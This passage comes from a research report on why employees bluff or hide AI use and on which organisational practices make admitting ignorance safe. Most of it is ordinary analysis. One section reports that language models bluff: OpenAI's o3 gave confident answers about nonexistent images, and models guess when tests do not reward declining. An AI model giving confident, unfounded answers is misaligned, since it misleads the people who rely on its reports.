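| Admitting ignorance is free | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Free, but errors are harder to catch | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | Yes |
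| Free, but answers are more often right | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | Yes |

In the last two rows, she does better by bluffing, even though nobody would hold it against her if she admitted she didn't know. In the row where her answer is more often right, the firm may be glad to have it. In the row where errors are merely harder to catch, the firm gets answers that are wrong 40% of the time instead of being told she doesn't know, and it catches only one in five of the errors.

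An employee who overestimates the AI can give an unreliable answer without meaning to bluff. If she believes the AI's answer is 85% likely to be right when the true figure is 60%, she decides as if the last row of the table applied, but her results match the second row. Removing the penalty for admitting ignorance doesn't help her, because she thinks the answer is good enough to give.

Errors in AI answers are harder to catch partly because the text has the right vocabulary and format, including footnotes. The reviewer may also trust the tool. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a Charter survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives said they trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees. Some of that trust may be justified, and the survey didn't measure how well anyone checks AI answers. But a manager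 who defers to AI is unlikely to notice when it gives a confident answer that has no basis.

AI can also make checking easier. Software can look up every citation in a memo within minutes, which raises the chance of catching an invented one, but only if it checks them against a real database. Repeated AI review did not protect the lawyer in the New York trademark case.

Managers should also give confident answers less credit than they used to. Suppose that, with AI, the number of employees who sound confident among the 50 who don't know the answer rises from 15 to 40. The manager then hears 85 confident answers, and only 45 (53%) come from people who know. Hesitation also becomes a weaker sign of ignorance, because five of the 15 people who hesitate know the answer, compared with five of 40 before. Many of the answers people take from AI will still be right, but the speaker can't defend them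 or say where they might fail, so a follow-up question would reveal more than the speaker's tone.

Employees can now avoid looking ignorant by asking a machine in private. *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which workers were 17 times more likely to ask an AI agent an obvious question than to ask their manager. The survey appears to come from Adobe, which sells AI software. Asking in private can help people who would otherwise have stayed silent get an answer, and AI is probably reliable on most obvious questions. But managers don't find out what their teams don't know, and can't correct wrong answers they never see.

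### The penalty for using AI

Instead of bluffing or admitting ignorance, an employee can pass on the AI's answer, say where it came from and add that she hasn't checked it. Her manager would then know what he needs to know, but experiments by Meyers, Bigman and Briker (2026) suggest that he could lose trust in her.

They used a game that *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes in detail. Workers wrote a social media post and reported how many minutes it had taken. Managers didn't see the post, only whether detection software had classified it as the worker's own writing, AI-generated or plagiarised. They then decided whether to rely on the reported time or pay to verify it. A manager earned $1.50 for relying on an honest report, nothing for relying on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 for verifying.

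The first study had 392 full-time managers with an average of 10.5 years of supervisory experience.

| How the software classified the post | Probability that a manager relied on the worker's report |
| --- | --- |
| Worker's own writing | 68% |
| AI-generated | 24% |
| Plagiarised | 11% |

The payoffs help in reading these figures. If verifying always leaves a manager with $1.00, relying on the report is better on average only when it is more than two thirds likely to be honest:

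1.00 ÷ 1.50 = 0.67

A manager whose estimate of the worker's honesty falls from 70% to 60% should therefore switch from relying to verifying. So the drop from 68% to 24% shows that many managers changed their decision, but their opinion of the workers may have fallen much less.

The managers also had a specific reason for suspicion, because someone who generates a post in two minutes has more room to exaggerate the time spent than someone who writes it in 20. That can't easily explain the whole drop in trust, which also appeared on standard survey measures and remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the worker seemed. But the game tested trust in a time report, and managers might react differently to a market analysis. The managers also learned of the AI use through software, so the study doesn't show how they would treat a worker who told them herself.

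Other evidence suggests that people disapprove of AI use even when they have no interests of their own to protect. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), 491 participants could spend some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had done a task with or without a language model. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied entirely on the model.

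People Matters' *Employees who use ChatGPT may be trusted less by managers* reports that, across the six studies by Meyers and colleagues, people who were trusted less also received worse ratings for performance and suitability for promotion. Neither the importance of the task nor the manager's own use of AI consistently reduced the penalty for using AI. The last study, conducted outside the laboratory, found that academic supervisors had less trust in graduate students who used AI more widely. This is only a correlation, and struggling students may have used AI more.

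An explicit policy of encouraging AI use reduced the loss of trust the most, but news reports disagree about how much. People Matters reports that the loss was no longer statistically significant, whereas HealthDay's *Using AI At Work Might Undermine The Boss' Trust In You* (2026) reports that it was much smaller but not eliminated. Both can be true, because a small loss may remain that the study could not distinguish from chance. Having no policy led to about the same loss of trust as banning AI, and the researchers note that most companies still had no dedicated policy in late 2025.

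Some companies have since moved towards bans. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a chief executive who forbade AI-generated text in internal messages after receiving too much of it, and another who threatened to fire the next person who sent unedited ChatGPT output. Their irritation is understandable, but the threat of dismissal gives employees a reason to disguise AI-generated text as well as a reason to write their own.

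Meyers and colleagues expect employees to respond to the loss of trust by using AI "without disclosing their use", since it makes them faster and better at their work, but they did not measure concealment. Their prediction fits the University of Melbourne's survey, in which most workers had hidden their use of AI at some point, though the survey can't show that they did so for fear of losing trust. Concealment is particularly harmful to checking, because a reviewer who thinks a careful colleague wrote the footnotes may not look up any of them, when she could have checked them all had she known a chatbot wrote them.

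Managers who rely on AI lose trust too. SciTechDaily's *How AI’s “Perfect” Emails Can Backfire With Your Team* reports on a survey of over 1,100 professionals by Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon. When AI had given only light help with a message, 83% considered the supervisor sincere, but only 40% to 52% did when AI had written much of it. The messages were congratulations, where sincerity matters more than in a budget report. Respondents were more lenient about their own use of AI than about their supervisors', so a manager who uses AI every day could still think less of an employee who does the same.

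### Pretending to know AI

Employees also have a reason to exaggerate their skill with AI, particularly when their employer promotes it. In the WalkMe poll that Lichtenberg covers, the share of workers who admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell by more than a third in a year. WalkMe is a software vendor and benefits if employers worry about their staff's skills.

Under the model, the fall could have several causes. Employees may have learned more and have less to pretend about. Admitting ignorance may have become less embarrassing as people noticed that their colleagues were learning too. Or employees may now overestimate what they know, as WalkMe's chief executive believes, and no longer feel that they are pretending. The poll doesn't show which explanation is right, and some respondents may have become less willing to admit pretending.

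Employees also suspect their leaders of bluffing. In the same poll, 53.6% said they had felt that a senior leader did not fully understand the AI strategy he or she was publicly promoting. This is their perception, since nobody tested the leaders. But an employee who believes her director got promoted without understanding the subject has little reason to think that admitting ignorance will help her own career.

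### People who bluff and models that do

O'Connor blames the reluctance to say "I don't know" partly on a lack of role models. People rarely say it in television interviews, and many media-training courses teach people to avoid it by acknowledging the question, moving to a safer topic and delivering a prepared message. She finds it ironic that language models, which make it easier for people to bluff, tend to bluff too. In one of OpenAI's tests, its 2025 model o3 gave confident answers about nonexistent images 86.7% of the time. OpenAI said it had trained o3's successor, GPT-5, to "fail gracefully" when it could not solve a task.

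AI models resemble employees most closely in their incentives. A model loses nothing by guessing on a test that gives no credit for declining to answer, just as an employee loses little by guessing if nobody checks her answers. O'Connor also suggests that models learned the habit from people, who trained them in a culture that rewards confidence. That is plausible, but researchers have not shown that models are overconfident because raters prefer confident wording.

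The comparison is weaker on motive. An employee may know she is guessing and hide it to protect her reputation, whereas a model has no career to protect. A developer can therefore change a model's behaviour directly by scoring its answers differently, but an employee will respond to a new scoring rule only if she believes her manager will follow it. If he praises honesty in a meeting and then promotes the colleague who always sounds sure, she has good reason to keep bluffing.

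## Which practices have made it normal to admit ignorance?

Hospitals, aviation authorities, intelligence agencies and weather services all had to get people to admit doubts and errors long before chatbots existed. Nurses and pilots report mistakes they have already made, while analysts and forecasters say in advance how unsure they are. None of these institutions was trying to encourage the exact words "I don't know", and what worked for one kind of admission may not work for another. The evidence is also much better for some practices than for others.

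### Why better-led hospital units reported more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) begins with a patient who was getting the wrong drug through a drip after heart surgery. Six health professionals had shared responsibility for the patient's care before a nurse noticed the error. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, expected hospital units with good leaders and working relationships to make fewer drug errors.

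She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. The units' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

Contrary to what she expected, units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. The severity of patients' illnesses did not explain this.

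Edmondson argues that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. The table shows three imaginary units and counts only errors that staff report themselves.

| | Errors made | Share reported | Reported | Hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open unit | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Fearful unit | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| Careful unit | 8 | 50% | 4 | 4 |

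A hospital director who sees only the reports would think the open unit was the worst of the three. She also couldn't tell the fearful unit from the careful one, although the fearful unit hides four times as many errors.

Two further findings support this explanation. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the detected error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, nurse managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made an error said she was made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

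However, the study covered only eight units, so a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from close to zero to about 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. Edmondson acknowledges that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that came to light, so she can't tell from her data whether open units also make fewer errors.

An independent check can show what share of errors staff report. If auditors find 50 errors in a sample of records and staff had reported ten of them, the reporting rate is about 20%. The rate can be far lower. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff reported.

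### From reporting errors to asking for help

Three years later, Edmondson (1999) gave the idea its usual name, psychological safety, in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. The term means a team's shared belief that members can admit an error or ask a question without being punished. She studied what she calls learning behaviour, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. These behaviours are closer to admitting ignorance than the hospital reports were.

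The study covered 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Members rated their team's psychological safety and learning behaviour, and managers outside the team also rated its learning and performance. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in members' ratings of learning behaviour and 35% of the variation in managers' ratings. The second figure is more trustworthy because the first relies on the same people for both measures, and someone who likes her team may rate everything about it highly.

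Edmondson found that teams with more belief in their own ability did not learn more than other teams when she controlled for psychological safety. This suggests that telling people how good they are won't make them ask more questions if they worry about how colleagues will react.

She also observed some of the teams directly. Members of one team that stained furniture used to respond to criticism of a finished part by looking for a fault in the critic's work. Later they thanked colleagues who pointed out drips. They also asked outsiders to look at parts without saying what the concern was, so the opinions they got were independent. Someone checking an AI's answer could do the same by asking a colleague the original question before showing her what the AI wrote.

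The study can't establish that psychological safety causes learning. All the teams worked for one company, and the surveys measured everything at about the same time. Successful teams may feel safe because nobody has had much reason to blame them. A good manager could also improve both safety and learning without one affecting the other.

Later researchers found similar associations elsewhere. A meta-analysis by Lance Frazier and colleagues found that people in psychologically safe teams tend to share more information and learn more. Combining many studies makes it less likely that the association is due to chance, but if most of them are correlational, the average still can't show that psychological safety causes these differences.

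### What happened when managers tried to create it

A randomised trial provides better evidence of cause. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2025) used data on more than 4,300 employees in over 500 teams at a global healthcare company. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety*, managers in two groups received emails encouraging them to hold regular one-to-one meetings. One group invited employees to say what mattered to them and where they needed support, while the other concentrated on getting tasks done.

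The meetings about employees' needs increased psychological safety, while those about tasks helped only where it was already moderate. The programme worked particularly well for junior leaders and for mostly male teams.

This is encouraging because emails are cheap to send and the managers needed no new authority. But the reported improvements are in people's perceptions of their team and its leader. Castro and colleagues do not report that employees admitted ignorance more often or made fewer errors. The sample also differs between versions of the paper. In Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), the trial covered over 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees. If teams left the analysis for reasons connected with the meetings, the result could be biased.

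### Limited protection for pilots who report

Aviation went further and changed the penalties. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, crashed into a mountain after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had the same misunderstanding and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but it had no way to warn other airlines.

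*Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) describes the confidential reporting system that US authorities created in response. Since 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have been able to send reports to NASA instead of to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Two experts read each report within three days and can send out a warning. Staff remove anything that could identify the people or companies involved before the report enters a public database. They also cut off the part of the form with the reporter's name and post it back to her as proof that she reported, and NASA keeps no record of who she is.

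NASA bars the analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time, which gives people who file reports more reason to trust them.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report against them, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may also learn of a violation from another source, such as radar records. It can then still find that the person broke the rules, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if four conditions hold:

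- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

These conditions make the protection quite narrow. A pilot who enters restricted airspace can avoid a suspension by reporting it promptly, but only if she entered by mistake. If the FAA records a violation against her, she can still report another mistake two years later, but she won't escape the penalty for it. NASA forwards any report of an accident or a crime to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

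Safety specialists call the wider principle "just culture". It exempts honest mistakes from punishment, but not recklessness or deliberate harm. For example, an engineer who misreads a figure and says so should not lose her job, but one who signs a safety certificate without looking at it might deserve to lose hers. The difficult cases are in between, such as a shortcut that everyone on the team takes because there isn't time for the full procedure. In these cases, advocates of just culture usually recommend coaching people and fixing whatever makes the shortcut attractive. The aviation waiver is stricter, because it doesn't cover deliberate violations.

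The waiver also departs from the just culture principle of judging people by what they did, regardless of how it turned out. Under the aviation rules, if two pilots make the same slip and one has an accident, only the other qualifies for the waiver.

The system has persuaded people to report. It received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's *CALLBACK*, the programme's newsletter, puts the current figure at more than 10,000 a month and the total at over 2.3 million. By 2021 the programme had issued more than 6,800 safety alerts and notices, and 12 other countries had similar systems. People can report automation failures and overreliance on automation, as well as near misses and confusing signs.

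These numbers don't show how many accidents the system prevented. Air travel also grew over those decades, and no comparable country's airlines served as a control group. Some people may report mainly to qualify for the waiver, although their reports can still be useful. Charles Billings, whom Hooey quotes, thought the value lay in studying the stories people tell rather than counting them.

Most employers can't copy the whole arrangement. Reporters trust NASA because it can't discipline them, and the FAA's promise is part of federal regulation. A firm's compliance department has neither advantage. It can promise not to punish honest reports, but employees will judge that promise by how the firm treated the last person who reported something.

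### How intelligence analysts must express doubt

Organisations can also require people to state their doubts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, does this through Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive gives analysts two sets of words for likelihood and defines each term by a range of probabilities.

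| Term | Alternative | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst may also state how much confidence she has in the basis for her judgement, which might be several good sources or a single doubtful one. She must put the likelihood and the confidence level in separate sentences. For example, she might write that a government will probably fall this year, and then that she has low confidence in this judgement because it relies on one informant. Readers then know what to expect, and that the estimate could change a lot if better information arrives.

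Under the directive, analysts should also explain what causes their uncertainty, including gaps in their knowledge, and say what new information would change their minds. This makes admitting ignorance part of doing the job properly. By this standard, a report that leaves out an important gap is worse, even if its conclusion turns out to be right.

Fixed definitions also let organisations check the words against results. If an analyst calls 40 events "likely", between 22 and 32 of them should happen. If only 15 do, she has been using the word too freely. Without a definition, she could say that "likely" meant something weaker.

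The ranges are still wide. Suppose an official should act only if an event is at least 70% likely. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, so he can't tell from the word whether to act.

Readers may also ignore the definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested similar terms from international reports on climate change. People tended to read the strong terms as less extreme than intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numbers next to the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Experiments with the directive's own terms had similar results. An organisation that adopts such a scale should therefore print the range every time it uses a term, not only in a glossary.

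Confidence levels have caused more trouble. In a paper written in 2019 and later released under freedom-of-information law, the National Intelligence University (2024) found that agencies disagreed about what the levels meant and that senior readers found them confusing. It saw no clear line between likelihood and confidence, because the same evidence affects both. It gave the example of a report that says one country will "almost certainly" invade another, then states low confidence in that judgement. Such a report follows the rule about separate sentences but makes no sense.

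The paper also noted that most reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. A label used on nearly every report is no more useful than a standard disclaimer under every chatbot answer.

This was a review of practice, not an experiment, so it can't show how often the levels misled anyone. There is also no simple comparison of intelligence reports with and without the directive. Agencies have tried other formats. According to a later CIA account, the Defense Intelligence Agency began a pilot in 1976 that added percentages to judgements in two of its main series of reports and used letters to show confidence in the sources. The agency later discontinued the pilot.

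### Why weather forecasters know how sure to be

Weather forecasters admit uncertainty every day, and people don't think less of them for announcing a 30% chance of rain. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained.

Weather forecasting makes it easier to be honest about uncertainty because forecasters answer much the same question repeatedly and find out within a day or so whether it rained, before they have forgotten why they gave the forecast. Their organisations can also score them with a rule such as the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities. A forecaster who keeps saying 90% when it rains on only 60% of those days will soon have to notice that they are overconfident.

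Weather forecasters also have good computer models and long records of past weather, so practice alone may not explain their success. But people without such tools can improve too. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead. In a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, its volunteers estimated the probability of events such as elections, wars and changes of leader.

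The organisers randomly chose some volunteers to receive about an hour of training in reasoning about probabilities. It taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average different estimates. The trained volunteers' Brier scores were roughly a tenth better than those of the untrained ones, a modest improvement but an impressive one for an hour's work. Because the organisers chose at random whom to train, the training probably caused the improvement.

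The volunteers chose to forecast in their free time and knew that the organisers would score them, so the trial doesn't show that an hour's training would help a reluctant employee whose forecasts nobody checks. The tournament questions were also written so that everyone could later agree on the answers, which is often not true of the questions clients ask consultants.

Competition can also undo some of the benefit of a good scoring rule. If only the winner gets a prize, a forecaster in the middle of the ranking may have a better chance of winning by claiming 100% on a few uncertain questions and hoping to be right. A firm that wants honest probabilities should be careful about giving a bonus only to its top forecaster.

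### When leaders admit what they don't know

Employees often learn from their manager's behaviour whether it is safe to admit ignorance. In Edmondson's study of work teams, a member of a publications team said its leader didn't want to hear when things were going badly. The team scored 3.9 for psychological safety, compared with 5.0 and 5.9 for two other teams with the same design and resources.

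Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for criticism and others to share criticism they had already received. A year later, psychological safety had risen in the teams whose leaders shared criticism, but asking for it had no lasting effect. One likely reason is that a manager who tells her team about a bad review takes a risk herself, while asking for criticism puts the risk on employees, who have to decide whether she means it.

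Leaders can also lose standing by admitting ignorance. Bradley Owens and David Hekman interviewed leaders in a range of organisations about humility, including the willingness to admit limits and mistakes. Humility worked best for leaders whose competence was not in doubt. Young, female and non-white leaders had to keep proving their competence, and they got less credit for the same behaviour. Interviews can't measure how large this penalty is, but they suggest that senior people with secure reputations should be the first to admit ignorance.

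How leaders word the admission may also matter. People in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments rated advisers lower if they said they were "not sure", but not if they gave a range. Nobody seems to have tested whether giving a range would protect the leaders who have most to lose by admitting ignorance.

### Does rewarding "I don't know" reward idleness?

A manager might reasonably worry that if saying "I don't know" has no consequences, employees will say it to avoid work. Some evidence supports this concern. Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli found that very high psychological safety was associated with worse performance on routine tasks, although holding teams collectively accountable reduced the problem. Edmondson also recognised that learning behaviour takes time and might make teams less efficient at highly repetitive work. She distinguished psychological safety from permissiveness.

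Much depends on what comes after "I don't know". Suppose a client asks whether she can end a contract early. An employee could reply only that he doesn't know, or he could say, "I don't know, because the file doesn't include the amendment from March. The Rotterdam office should have it, and I'll ask them today." To give the second reply, he had to read the file closely enough to notice what was missing, and his manager can check whether he did.

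The difference is also large for the firm. Suppose employees face 100 questions on which a guess would be right 60% of the time. If they guess, they give 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. If they simply decline, they give no answers. If they refer the questions to colleagues who can answer 80 of them and are right 95% of the time, the firm gets 76 right answers and four wrong ones, and 20 questions remain unanswered.

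ODNI makes a similar distinction. Under its directive, analysts must explain gaps in their knowledge but should not "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". When the evidence is incomplete, as it nearly always is, an analyst therefore has to say what is missing and still give her best estimate.

To get the waiver in the aviation system, a pilot must write an account of the incident within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations.

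Some people may still refer every difficult question to someone else. To check for this, a manager can occasionally ask for a best guess when an employee declines to answer. If the guesses are usually right, the employee is declining too often. The same test, which Zong and colleagues used on language models, can also help an employee who is merely underconfident.

### When the outcome arrives too late

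Calibration training depends on feedback, and much professional work provides little. Suppose someone says she is 80% sure each time but is right only 70% of the time. It takes about 64 answers before a ten-point shortfall like this begins to stand out from bad luck:

2 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 64) = 0.10

A weather forecaster who makes one such forecast a day reaches that number in about two months. A consultant who makes one a quarter needs 16 years, and must also learn how each one turned out. A lawyer may never learn whether a contract clause she was sure about would hold up in court if nobody challenges it.

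The other practices depend less on quick outcomes. An analyst can name a gap in her knowledge before anyone knows whether she is right, and a manager can thank her for it the same day. For error reporting, somebody has to notice the error, but a long series of similar cases isn't necessary. These practices can make people more willing to express doubt, but without feedback they may still express it about the wrong things.

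An organisation can sometimes create the missing feedback from its own records. Even expert radiologists make errors on 10% to 15% of mammograms, so one missed tumour is weak evidence of how good a radiologist is, and it may be discovered only much later. When Kim Adcock became head of radiology at Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, he used years of patient records to show each radiologist how often they had missed a tumour. The radiologists could see whether their error rates were within the expected range, and re-examine the images they had misread to work out why.

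## What rules should an organisation set for AI-assisted answers?

Checking every AI answer thoroughly would use up much of the time AI saves, so an organisation has to decide which answers to check thoroughly. It also needs rules that make it safe for staff to voice doubts. The evidence for these measures varies. We call a measure "tested" if an experiment has measured its effect on people working with AI, "inferred" if its support comes from another field, a calculation or a simulation, and "untested" if it rests on reasoning alone.

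### Sorting questions by the cost of an error

An organisation can let AI answer a question alone, have someone review the answer, or give the question to an expert. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain type of question. A review costs 5 and leaves 5% of the answers wrong. An expert costs 30 and gets 1% wrong. The table shows the average cost per question, including the cost of the errors that remain.

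| Cost of one error | AI alone | AI with review | Expert | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.00 | 5.50 | 30.10 | AI alone |
| 50 | 20.00 | 7.50 | 30.50 | Review |
| 1,000 | 400.00 | 55.00 | 40.00 | Expert |

With these numbers, review becomes worthwhile when an error costs more than about 14, and an expert when it costs more than 625. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the general condition for review to be cheaper than accepting the answer:

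chance the answer is right < 1 − share wrong after review − (cost of review ÷ cost of error)

If an error costs 50, the cutoff is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 85%. This is the earlier confidence threshold, adjusted for the price and quality of the review. The rule is inferred from algebra, not from observing reviewers.

To use a confidence cutoff, a firm has to test the model's stated confidence on the firm's own past questions with known answers. It should choose the cutoff using one batch of questions, test it on another, and not relax it if the second batch goes badly.

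A test with no errors is weaker evidence of a model's reliability than it seems. To be 95% confident that a model is wrong less than 3% of the time, a firm needs 99 test answers with no errors. For an error rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. These numbers assume that the cases are independent. Invoices from the same supplier are not, so 99 of them provide much less evidence than 99 independent cases.

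A firm should also keep checking a random sample of the answers that AI gives alone, because reviewers who look only at flagged answers miss errors in the rest. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated US food-benefit payments, including one scenario in which AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect. In that scenario, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and adding ordinary reviews raised this to 25.

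### When review costs more than it saves

Suppose a firm asks a model 1,000 questions. The model gives high-confidence answers to 700 of them, and 97% of those are right. It gives lower-confidence answers to the other 300, and 60% of those are right. Each error costs 50 and each review costs 5.

| Policy | Errors left | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 21 + 120 = 141 | 7,050 | 0 | 7,050 |
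| Review the 300, after which 95% are right | 21 + 15 = 36 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 3,300 |
| Review the 300, but let through 80% of the wrong answers | 21 + 96 = 117 | 5,850 | 1,500 | 7,350 |

Good review cuts the total cost by more than half, but weak review makes it higher than it would be with no review. Reviewing the other 700 answers as well would cost 3,500 and could save at most 1,050.

The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful, that delay does no harm and that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. The 80% is how often people followed wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. They were solving puzzles, so a professional reviewer would probably follow wrong advice less often.

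To pay for themselves, the reviewers have to catch 30 of the 120 wrong answers (25%), or 48 (40%) if they also change 18 of the 180 right answers to wrong ones. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated reviews of an environmental AI system and found that a reviewer who was right 70% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 84.2%. The model was right about 93% of the time on the cases it sent for review, so only a reviewer who was right more often than that could have helped.

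Review helps only when reviewers can and do disagree with the model. They need the source documents, enough knowledge to judge them, and the authority to delay a report that a client is waiting for. A firm can test whether reviewers disagree often enough by adding answers it knows are wrong to the review queue and counting how many they approve. It should also count how many correct answers they change. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends both measures but includes no study of human reviewers.

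Reviewers may also check less carefully when they believe the model rarely makes mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gave an AI reviewer short business briefs drafted by another AI, each with nine figures to check against company filings. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The study tested one model following explicit instructions about costs, so people may not behave the same way. It still seems wise to give reviewers the error rate from the firm's own tests instead of the supplier's claims.

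Making answers quicker to check may improve quality more than buying better AI. In Lijo's mathematical model of a worker who checks sensibly, better AI mostly reduces the time spent checking. The share of errors that slip through stays the same until the AI is good enough to use without checking. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and missing one wastes ten hours, so that share is about 0.85%. If linking every claim to the right page halved the time needed to find an error, the share would also halve. The exact result depends on his assumptions about how people search for errors.

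When there are too many doubtful answers to review, organisations should consider more than risk in deciding which to check first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on the harm an error would do, the effort the review takes and whether the reviewer can fix the problem. For example, a reviewer can look up a doubtful citation but not next year's exchange rate, even though the exchange-rate forecast may be the riskiest number in a memo. On the paper's own benchmark, though, this ranking and a simple ranking by risk scored nearly the same on one measure when reviewers could see a fifth of the answers.

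### Rules for the people who use the answers

| Rule | Status | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write down your own answer before consulting AI | Tested, with mixed results | Experiments on overreliance and a trial with physicians |
| Say what you checked and how | Untested | – |
| Disclose AI use without penalty | Partly tested | Managers' loss of trust shrank under a policy that encouraged AI use |
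| Accept "not established" as a finished answer | Inferred | Standards for intelligence analysts |
| Report near misses without blame | Inferred | Aviation reporting |
| Credit colleagues who catch errors | Untested | – |
| Score recurring forecasts | Inferred | Weather forecasting and forecasting tournaments |

**One rule is to have people form their own answer before they see the AI's.** *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced overreliance. But a trial with physicians suggests that the rule can worsen performance when the AI's advice is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 US physicians to use a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start of each case or only after making their own assessment. Those who used it from the start scored 85% and those who formed their own view first scored 82%, a difference that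 could be chance. However, the group that used AI from the start did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The AI alone did about as well as either group, so the physicians had little bad advice to resist. The rule is mainly meant to protect people when the AI is wrong, and the trial doesn't show whether forming a view first does that.

It did reveal a practical problem. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and these answers seem to have influenced the model even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the chat contained them and 3% when it did not. An employee should therefore write her answer somewhere the model can't see it, then ask the question in a new chat.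 Otherwise she may mistake a repeat of her own answer for a second opinion.

Prompts that ask users to think also vary in how well they work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, people who had to examine the AI's assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether its work contained errors. Those who had to consider "what if" questions were less accurate than people who got no prompt. Most of the differences in overreliance could be due to chance, so a firm should test a prompt before making it compulsory.

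**Staff should state what they checked in AI-assisted work.** A useful note might read, "I opened all 12 cases and read the passages we cite. The market figures on page 4 come from Claude and nobody has checked them." The next reader then knows where to start, and a manager can test the note by opening two of the cases. The label "AI-assisted, human-reviewed" gives a reader almost none of this information. People may avoid disclosing AI use if it makes their manager trust them less, so a firm that wants honest notes should say in writing which uses it welcomes, and managers should not mark people down for reporting them.

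An answer of "not established" is complete only if the analyst states what is missing. Asked whether a supplier has ever paid a fine for pollution, an analyst might reply, "Not established. The regulator's online register shows no fines since 2015, and I haven't seen the earlier paper records. I'd put the chance of an earlier fine at about 10%." The client can then decide whether the paper records are worth checking. If the manager sends the reply back and asks for a plain yes or no, the analyst will probably leave out the doubt next time.

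**Errors and near misses.** UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026) proposes a short form for reporting near misses, such as an invented citation that someone catches before publication. The form records the task, the tool, what went wrong and what prevented harm. As in Edmondson's hospitals, a rise in reports may be a good sign. If reports suddenly stop while AI use is growing, the article recommends looking into why. It gives no results from a firm that has tried this.

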